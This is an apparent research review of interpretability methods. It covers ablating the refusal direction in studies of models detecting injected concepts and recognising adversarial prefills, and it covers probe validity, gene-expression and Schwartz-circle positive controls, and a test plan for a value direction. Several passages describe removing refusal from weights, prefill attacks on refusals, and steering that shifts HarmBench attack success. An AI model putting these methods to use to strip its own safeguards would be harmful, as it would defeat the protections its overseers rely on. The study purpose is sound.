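1. Compute a steering vector for a concept such as bread, by subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words from the activation for a request to talk about bread.
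2. Tell the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" in half of the trials.
3. Add the vector in some trials and nothing in the others.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A second model graded the answers and counted incoherent ones as failures to detect. The main experiments used 500 concepts and Gemma 3 27B, which usually answered no. Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they estimated the refusal direction in the usual way, from harmful and harmless requests, and ablated it.

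| Gemma 3 27B, steering strength 2 | Unaltered | Refusal ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injected concept | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected it and named it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported a concept when there was none | 0% | 7.3% |

The experiment used a strength of 2 because the ablated model lost coherence at higher strengths. Doubling the strength to 4 in the unaltered model raised detection to only 38%.

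Macar and colleagues repeated the ablation in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The peak gain in detection, after subtracting false positives, ranged from 14.6 percentage points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma. Ablating a random direction of matched magnitude usually gave no gain. The peaks somewhat overstate the gain, because each is the best of many combinations of layer and strength, and each combination had only ten trials without an injection.

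A different intervention, a small amount of extra preference training, supports the same explanation. The researchers trained the five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers per condition. Training the models to affirm some functional counterpart of internal states increased detection in all five and kept false positives near zero. Training them to sound emotional increased false positives sharply, and training them to hedge had no effect. The content of the denial therefore seems to matter more than the style of the answer.

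### Suppression without variance

Ablating the refusal direction in the running model raised detection almost sixfold, but someone looking for the cause of these denials in the concept vectors would probably have missed refusal. After the 500 vectors were scaled to equal length, their first principal component explained 18.4% of their variance. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.09, so projecting refusal out of it would remove less than 1% of its squared length.

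These results are compatible because refusal can affect the report without affecting how concepts differ from one another. Suppose the model answers yes when its evidence of an injection exceeds a threshold, and refusal raises that threshold by the same amount in every trial. Refusal then adds no variance across trials, but it still changes many answers from yes to no. So even if a signal accounts for little of the variance, as Reblitz-Richardson found for refusal in OLMo-3, it may not be safe to ignore when the target is something the model reports.

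The researchers added the concept vectors to the model, so the variance of these vectors is not the variance of the model's ordinary activations. The comparison shows only that refusal is not the main difference between the injected concepts.

### What remained after removing the main detection direction

Macar and colleagues also removed a direction from the concept vectors. To find it, they split the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often, then took the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This difference had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first principal component. The direction seemed to separate factual content from uncertainty, and steering along it made the model's answers more assertive.

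To see how much this direction mattered, they exchanged parts of the vectors between the two groups.

| Concepts | Original detection rate | Score along the direction exchanged | Everything else exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The main direction therefore mattered about as much as everything else combined. The researchers then projected it out of the often-detected vectors and computed three principal components of the remainder. These ran from casual to formal language, from concrete to abstract concepts, and from emotions to careers. Steering along each of the three triggered detection on its own. This is the important evidence, because any remainder has principal components, whether or not they affect detection.

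The three components also triggered detection when the researchers reversed their sign. A single direction that makes the model say yes can't explain all of these detections, because a vector and its opposite have opposite scores along every direction, and at most one of the two scores can exceed a positive threshold.

This example is useful for value research because it shows that removing a dominant component can reveal weaker structure. But the removed component accounted for half of the effect under study, so it was part of the target rather than a nuisance signal.

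The researchers traced detection to features in later layers that push the model towards answering no. Injection suppresses these features, and restoring their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The features behaved similarly after refusal ablation, so they appear to be separate from refusal. But some earlier features that carry evidence of an injection were less closely related to detection in the ablated model. Macar and colleagues suggest that ablation may have led the model to use mechanisms that the original model does not use.

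### When refusal is the evidence

Ablating refusal can also make self-reports less accurate. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied *prefills*, text that someone else places at the start of a model's answer as if the model had written it. Attackers use prefills to get round refusals. They had ten models continue prefilled answers to 1,085 harmful prompts, then asked each model whether it had meant to give the answer or had given it by accident.

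They measured recognition as the share of ordinary answers that a model claimed as intended minus the share of prefilled answers that it claimed. A model that always claims its own answers and never claims prefilled ones would score 100 points. No model was reliable, and where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed 25.3% of the prefilled answers on average.

When the models disowned an answer, they often cited safety or policy, so Nguyen and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from the weights of six models. They also ablated ten random directions, one at a time, in five of those models. The table gives the gap in percentage points over all prompts.

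| Model | Unaltered | Refusal ablated | Random direction ablated, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 (6.0 to 15.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 (3.8 to 7.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 (−4.4 to −1.8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 (1.0 to 6.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 (14.7 to 19.9) |

The effect is clearly specific to refusal only in Gemma-3-27B. Random directions, shown in the last column, closed about 60% of the gap in Llama and Gemma-3-12B, 77% in Qwen3-8B and all of it in Qwen3-14B. Without that comparison, refusal would seem to account for nearly all of the recognition in every model.

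The gap between the two claim rates also doesn't show how each rate changed. In Qwen3-14B, ablating refusal lowered the claim rate for ordinary answers from 83.9% to 74.1% and raised it for prefilled ones from 42.1% to 73.6%. After random ablation, the rates were 84.8% and 87.6%, respectively. In Gemma-3-12B, ablating refusal lowered both rates to about 18%. The search for a refusal direction in that model had found none that left its other behaviour intact, so this result is weak evidence about refusal.

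The Qwen models seem to have recognised harmful content more than they recognised someone else's writing. When the prefill was harmless and unrelated to the request, the gap in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B was within one point of zero. These models probably used an inclination to refuse as the evidence that an answer was not their own, and ablation removed that evidence. In the concept experiment, refusal instead suppressed a report that was based on other evidence. Refusal might either hide a value or help express it, so a change after ablation does not by itself show which it was doing.

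### Random-direction controls

A random direction should contain little of any particular concept, so a change that follows its removal comes from the procedure or from general disruption. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a fitted direction reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 answers but barely changed how often the behaviour occurred, leaving 19 and 23 cases.

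Removing random directions had a surprisingly large effect in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, since such directions normally hold a tiny share of the variance. In Qwen3-14B, all ten gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the effect may come from editing the weights rather than from the directions. A sham edit that runs the same code and saves the weights again without removing anything could test this. The random ablations changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one point, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

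Comparing the refusal direction with one random direction is not enough. Even with ten random directions, the refusal direction would have the largest effect about 9% of the time if it were no different from a random one. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 19 random directions.

The controls should also disturb the model as much as the direction under study does. Ferrara (2026) points out in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* that two steering vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by different amounts. Ferrara rescaled the random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the vector under test, to within 3%. Rescaling doesn't work for ablation, because removing a direction has the same effect whatever its length. A researcher could instead collect unrelated directions from ordinary text and keep those whose removal changes the next-token probabilities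 about as much as removing the direction under study does.

### Hidden signal, bias or damage

An increase in reports after ablation could mean that the model had a signal it did not report, that ablation made it more likely to say yes to any question, or that ablation damaged it.

There is evidence that models contain a hidden signal, which nobody has ablated. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and stopped the injection before asking the model about them. The probability of a yes was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. But when they converted the activations of intermediate layers directly into word probabilities, the probability of yes approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then fell sharply. Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection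 raised the final probability to 39.9%, with 0.8% false positives. They did not test what weakens the signal in the last layers, so refusal is only one possible cause.

Macar and colleagues' figures could also mean that ablation made Gemma readier to report injections without making it any better at telling them apart from normal trials. Suppose the strength of the model's evidence follows a bell curve in trials with an injection and another of the same width in trials without one. The 63.8% detection rate and 7.3% false positive rate after ablation put the centres of the curves 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the curves stayed the same and the threshold for reporting an injection rose until detection fell to the 10.8% seen before ablation, false positives would fall to about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the 0% observed.

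A low false positive rate does not rule out the possibility that the injection itself biases the model towards answering yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in Llama-3.1-8B. The model seemed to detect some injections with 97% accuracy, but the same injections pushed it just as strongly towards yes when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model could also identify which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, and a bias towards yes cannot explain that result.

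The bias can also be specific to a type of question. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) gave Qwen3-235B strong injections at layer 30 and asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It said yes in 29% of coherent answers, which is below its detection rate at the same layer, so bias does not explain all of its detections there. At many other layers, however, the model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

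Correctly naming the concept is better evidence than saying yes, though steering makes a model talk about the concept anyway. The same intervention can also reveal a signal or create a bias, depending on the prompt. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a model that also processes images. Under one prompt, adding one direction led the model to identify 38.7% of injected concepts correctly, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under another prompt, the same direction raised false alarms to 83%, and the model reported invented thoughts such as "apple".

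Removing denial also doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Ferrara injected a direction for pain into Qwen2.5-7B, with and without extra weights that another team had trained to stop it denying feelings. With the extra weights, under one wording of the question, the model said at least 90% of the time that it noticed something unemotional, whether or not anything had been injected. It never named pain, although a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness with at least 98% accuracy.

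Damage to the model probably doesn't explain most of the gain in Gemma. The grader counted incoherent answers as failures, so incoherence would have lowered the detection rate, and random ablations usually produced no gain. In the prefill study, general disruption or the editing procedure is a serious alternative explanation for the results in four of the five models.

The best-supported explanation of the Gemma result is therefore a real signal and a lower threshold for reporting it. It is less clear what the signal represents. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used prompts to push four models towards a concept without changing their activations, and the models often reported this as an injection too. The models may be detecting something unusual rather than a change to their activations.

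The three explanations predict different results in further tests of the ablated model.

| Test | Hidden signal | Bias towards yes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about an injection when there was none | Few yes answers | Many | Some, often incoherent |
| Inject a concept, then ask a question whose answer is plainly no | Few yes answers | Many | Some |
| Ask which of ten sentences received the injection | More accurate than before | No more accurate | Less accurate |
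| Ablate random directions instead | No similar gain | No similar gain | Similar change |

The same tests suit a model that expresses a value only after refusal ablation. The researcher can have the model choose between two options instead of asking whether it holds the value, and repeat each choice with the order reversed, so that a habit of agreeing or of picking the first option doesn't bias the result. The researcher can also train a probe for the value on the unaltered model's activations for the same prompts. If the probe predicts the ablated model's choices, the original model probably already contained the information. Otherwise, the ablation may have created the preference.

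## Testing whether the cleaned direction measures the value

Researchers usually judge a cleaned direction by how well it predicts the value label on new prompts. A direction must pass this test to be useful as a measure of the value, but it may pass and still respond to refusal. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change refusal and the value separately and see which changes the score.

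### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument. Let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every case with the target scores at least 1, and every case without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all the positive cases above all the negative ones and have a perfect AUC. But if N changes while T is fixed, s₁ stays the same and s₂ changes by α.

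The argument also works for α between −1 and 0, which a correction can leave behind. In the toy dataset, three methods (LEACE, SPLINCE and projecting out the estimated refusal direction) all left V − 0.4R, which is s₂ with α = −0.4. Each method labelled the value perfectly but gives a lower value score whenever the model refuses.

A more direct measure is the change in score when only refusal changes, divided by the change when only the value changes. The table gives this ratio for four directions in the toy dataset, with all scores computed from the original activations.

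| Direction | AUC for the value | Effect of refusal relative to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, d | 0.91 | 13.5 |
| True value vector, v | 0.91 | 6.0 |
| d after projecting out the estimated refusal direction | 1.00 | −0.4 |
| d after projecting out the true r | 1.00 | 0 |

The true value vector does badly because it overlaps with r, though it may still be the best vector for steering. The ratio shows how well a direction measures the value, but not whether the model uses that direction.

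### Equally accurate probes can differ in nuisance sensitivity

Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, the study fitted 70 standard probes, using three methods at seven layers, and 35 more after projecting out the nuisance. The target and nuisance labels agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts. There were four main measures:

- *Decodability* is the AUC for the target on test texts with the same correlation as the training texts.
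- *Leakage* is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label. This differs from the leakage in the earlier section, which came from the correction itself.
- *Conflict* is the AUC for the target on only those texts where the two labels disagree. It is a stress test, and a score of −N would pass it perfectly.
- *Nuisance sensitivity* is the average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the average gap between texts with and without the target. At 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would.

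Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews. A language model edited the other texts, for example by swapping the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography. Two language models then checked every edit, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. The share kept ranged from 41% for restaurant reviews to 93% for biographies. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much the score moves when neither label changes.

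The next table covers training data in which the labels agreed 90% of the time. It includes only standard probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, within 0.01 of its AUC.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
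| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Two equally accurate occupation probes could differ more than fourfold in how strongly they responded to gender. Placebo edits typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. Choosing the most accurate probe was not a reliable safeguard, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Checking that a probe responds to the target was not enough either. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded strongly to edits about service, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

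In the product reviews, the sensitivity comes from how the training examples were labeled rather than from how the features occur in ordinary reviews. Negation is ordinarily about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet when the training labels agreed 90% of the time, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A value direction can therefore be sensitive to refusal if the two coincide in the researcher's own prompts, even if they are unrelated in general.

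Training on decorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect. For the biographies and product reviews, the average shift among the most accurate probes was within 0.08 of zero. For the restaurant reviews, it still reached 0.28 in Qwen. Shifts in opposite directions also partly cancelled out, so the median signed shift among competitive probes was 0.07, while the median absolute shift was 0.25. The food and service directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so some of the sensitivity probably comes from real overlap, as it does for v in the toy dataset.

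Erasing the nuisance also lowered the sensitivity of Qwen's logistic probe. On the biographies, it fell from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and on the restaurant reviews it fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Klein estimated the nuisance separately within each target class, which keeps the target out of the estimate. But with 2,000 training texts and 90% agreement, only about 100 texts in each class had the rarer nuisance label, so estimation error may explain some of the remaining sensitivity.

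Researchers can use the conflict score to choose a better probe without writing any edits. Choosing the standard probe with the best conflict score on development data, instead of the one with the best accuracy, lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 in the settings where the usual choice was sensitive. AUC fell by at most 0.012 on average. When the erased probes were also available, one of them always had the best conflict score, and choosing it lowered sensitivity in every setting.

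The weakest part of the study is the quality of the edits. Two other language models judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. In another test, on toxicity probes, Klein swapped the social group that a comment mentioned, and the judges rejected most of the swaps because they also changed the claim. Edits for refusal are likely to have a similar problem, because an edit that makes a model refuse a request often also makes the request conflict with benevolence.

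### Positive controls in gene expression

A direction that has lost the value along with the nuisance will not respond to refusal either, so researchers also need a positive control.

Somekh, Shen-Orr and Kohane (2019), in *Batch correction evaluation framework using a-priori gene-gene associations*, used pairs of genes whose activity should rise and fall together. Their data came from GTEx, a large collection of gene expression measurements from human tissues, taken mostly after death. The time between death and sampling has a visible effect on the measurements. Their method had three steps:

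1. From a database that combines thousands of experiments, take 1,935 gene pairs with strong evidence of an association and 1,555 pairs with almost none.
2. Correct the data for six tissues in five different ways.
3. Calculate the correlation of each pair in the corrected data, and measure how well its significance separates the true pairs from the false ones.

Linear regression and ComBat adjusted for known nuisances, such as age, batch and time since death. The other three corrections removed hidden factors estimated from the data, including the nine or ten leading principal components. Correcting for known nuisances separated the pairs better than removing hidden factors. In fat tissue, the insulin receptor gene INSR and its signalling partner PTPN11 had a correlation of 0.534 after linear regression and about zero after removal of the principal components.

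The test must include the false pairs because a leftover batch effect makes many genes rise and fall together, which strengthens the correlations of true pairs too. A test with only true pairs could therefore favour leaving the data uncorrected. The hidden-factor corrections moved the correlations of both kinds of pair towards zero, so they had removed real associations along with the false ones.

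The reference list is imperfect. Somekh and colleagues acknowledge that some "false" pairs may be associated in a particular tissue. The database also draws on expression data, so a nuisance signal common to many experiments could be mistaken for a biological association.

### Schwartz's circle as a positive control

Values have no comparable database, but Schwartz's theory predicts which of them should be similar and which should conflict. Abootorabi and colleagues used these predictions to compare seven steering methods on 20 values. For two values k steps apart on the circle, the predicted similarity is

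cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They compared these predictions with the actual cosines for all 190 pairs of value vectors.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, four methods that build vectors from differences between activations had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the theory's circular structure. Three methods that optimise a vector for its effect on the output had correlations of 0.03 to 0.12, below the 0.22 for raw activations. Steering with the activation-based vectors made the model choose value-aligned answers 9 to 12 percentage points more often, compared with 6 to 10 for the optimised vectors. Vectors can therefore steer well without reproducing the circular structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, three of the four activation-based methods steered much better than the optimised ones.

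The match persisted with new examples and with paraphrased texts, so it doesn't depend on particular wording. When the vectors matched the circle better, steering towards one value was also more likely to strengthen neighbouring values and weaken opposing ones in the model's behaviour. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, overstate the certainty because they treat the 190 pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the positions of the values on the circle many times would give a fairer test.

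Even a real match is weak evidence that a direction measures a value the model holds, because the circle can be recovered from language alone. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) used a text embedding model to convert the 57 statements of a values questionnaire into vectors, then subtracted their average from each. The resulting similarities between values correlated at 0.74 with those from human answers in 49 countries, although the model had answered no questions.

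*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that word vectors for the months form a circle if how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. Its examples do not include values, but the same mechanism might apply to them.

The circle also doesn't measure priorities. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* distinguishes the structure of values, which the circle describes, from their hierarchy, which is how important each value is to a person. A model could represent the relations between tradition and its neighbours perfectly while giving tradition no weight in its choices. Han and colleagues compared value directions from answers where the model expresses a value unprompted with directions from answers where it is instructed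 to express one. They found the circle in what the two kinds of direction share, but not in the differences between them. A match with the circle therefore can't be used to distinguish a model's own values from its ability to act on values it has been given.

A match also does not show that refusal is gone. If every value vector contains the same amount of refusal, the averaging step that Abootorabi and colleagues use removes it exactly, so the test cannot detect it.

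Uneven contamination could even create a match with the theory. Suppose refusal is strongest in the vector for power and falls off as a cosine on both sides of the circle. If refusal is a modest part of each vector and the remaining parts are unrelated to one another, the similarities between vectors would still have a linear correlation of about 0.70 with the theory, higher than the 0.51 reached by the best method in the study. If a match disappears after refusal is removed, either the correction destroyed real value structure or refusal had produced the match.

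### Directions depend on their prompts

A direction also needs to work on prompts unlike those used to estimate it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël kept the tasks identical but wrote six ways to present them as tests and six ways to present them as ordinary use, then estimated a direction from each of the 36 pairs.

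Two directions from the same combination but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations averaged only 0.37. Changing the description of ordinary use could also reverse the sign of a correlation. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the test-recognition score's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.94 with one description and −0.82 with another. Agreement between random halves of one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures the concept.

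Standard refusal data have a related weakness. A classifier using only word counts separated their harmful and harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built control directions from the same prompts, using the same estimation method but scrambled labels. The real directions beat their controls by two standard deviations in only three of 11 combinations of model and concept, which covered test recognition and refusal. The refusal scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

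### Steering with refusal measured alongside

Ablation can test whether the model uses a direction, which edits to the prompt can't show. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablations of three directions meant to predict when a model gives in and changes its answer, with probe scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Ablating the highest-scoring direction reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Ablating the other two didn't change behaviour, although even the weakest had predicted the label significantly better than chance. Three models are too few to set a threshold score, but a statistically significant score clearly doesn't guarantee that ablating the direction will change behaviour.

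Steering with a cleaned direction should change how often the model expresses the value. It may also change how often the model refuses requests, sometimes by a larger amount. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination. They added a hallucination vector during training to reduce how much the model learned the trait, then removed the vector afterwards. In Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest steering reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 91.2% to 6.3%, while the hallucination score fell much less, to 70%.

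Part of this effect may be indirect, since the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal and steering may have prevented that. The models' answers stayed coherent throughout, so checking coherence would not have revealed the change in refusal. For sycophancy, the refusal tests gave conflicting results. In the same model, the strongest steering left the HarmBench figure at 48%, lowered another measure of harmful answers from 67% to 61%, and raised compliance with unsafe prompts on a third test from 42% to 59%. These results come from single runs, but they are a good reason to use more than one test of refusal.

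A low cosine with the refusal direction can't replace this measurement. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same difference in cosine predicted a change in attack success about five times as large in Qwen2.5-32B as in Llama-2-7B. *SteeringSafety* (2025) also reports that steering refusal changed nearly everything its benchmark measured, and that the effect on commonsense morality was severe in Llama-3.1-8B but negligible in Qwen2.5-7B.

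### A test plan for one value and refusal

The following plan uses tradition as the example value and starts with a direction from which a researcher has already removed refusal. The researcher should choose the layer, the token position and the criteria for success before seeing any results.

1. **Matched edits.** Take new prompts from the balanced design and change only refusal, for instance by replacing "apply for a permit" with "forge a permit". In separate copies, change only the sentence about the family's tradition. Forging also adds harm, so include some harmless requests with and without an instruction to decline. Have people check that each edit changes only what it should. Then divide the average effect of the refusal edits by that of the tradition edits, and report the average absolute shift too. If individual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 pairs give a margin of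 error of about 0.05.

2. **Placebo edits.** Reword the same prompts without changing tradition or refusal. These edits should alter about as many words as the refusal edits do, or they will make the normal variation look too small.

3. **A positive control.** Among prompts the model answers, check that the tradition edits still move the cleaned score clearly. Measure the change in standard deviations of the score, because projection shortens vectors. As a secondary check, apply the same correction to directions for the other values and compare their match with Schwartz's circle before and after.

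4. **Held-out prompt families.** Repeat the first three steps on prompts with different templates, topics and reasons for refusal, preferably by different writers. Estimate the direction separately in each family and report the cosines between the estimates. If the correction used labels, the shuffled-feature check belongs here as well.

5. **Steering.** Add the direction at several strengths and record how often the model chooses the traditional option. At each strength, also measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests on at least two benchmarks, with random directions as controls. Compare the cleaned and original directions at strengths that have the same effect on tradition.

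6. **Before and after.** Report every result for both directions, including those that the correction made worse.

The clearest evidence against the cleaned direction would be refusal edits still moving its score more than placebo edits do in the held-out families. A positive shift means some of the original contamination remains. A negative shift suggests the correction subtracted too much, as with the −0.4 in the toy dataset. The direction also fails if tradition edits no longer move the score, even if refusal edits don't either.

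If steering along the direction changes refusal but not whether the model chooses traditional options, we should not call it a tradition direction. If steering changes both, tradition may be a cause of refusal, so this result alone doesn't count against the direction. A poor match with Schwartz's circle is even weaker evidence against it, because a theory of human values may not describe a language model.

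The plan may also fail at the first step if people reject most of the refusal edits because the edits also change the value. The researcher then cannot use the prompts to test whether the direction measures the value separately from refusal, and needs different prompts or a narrower definition of the value.
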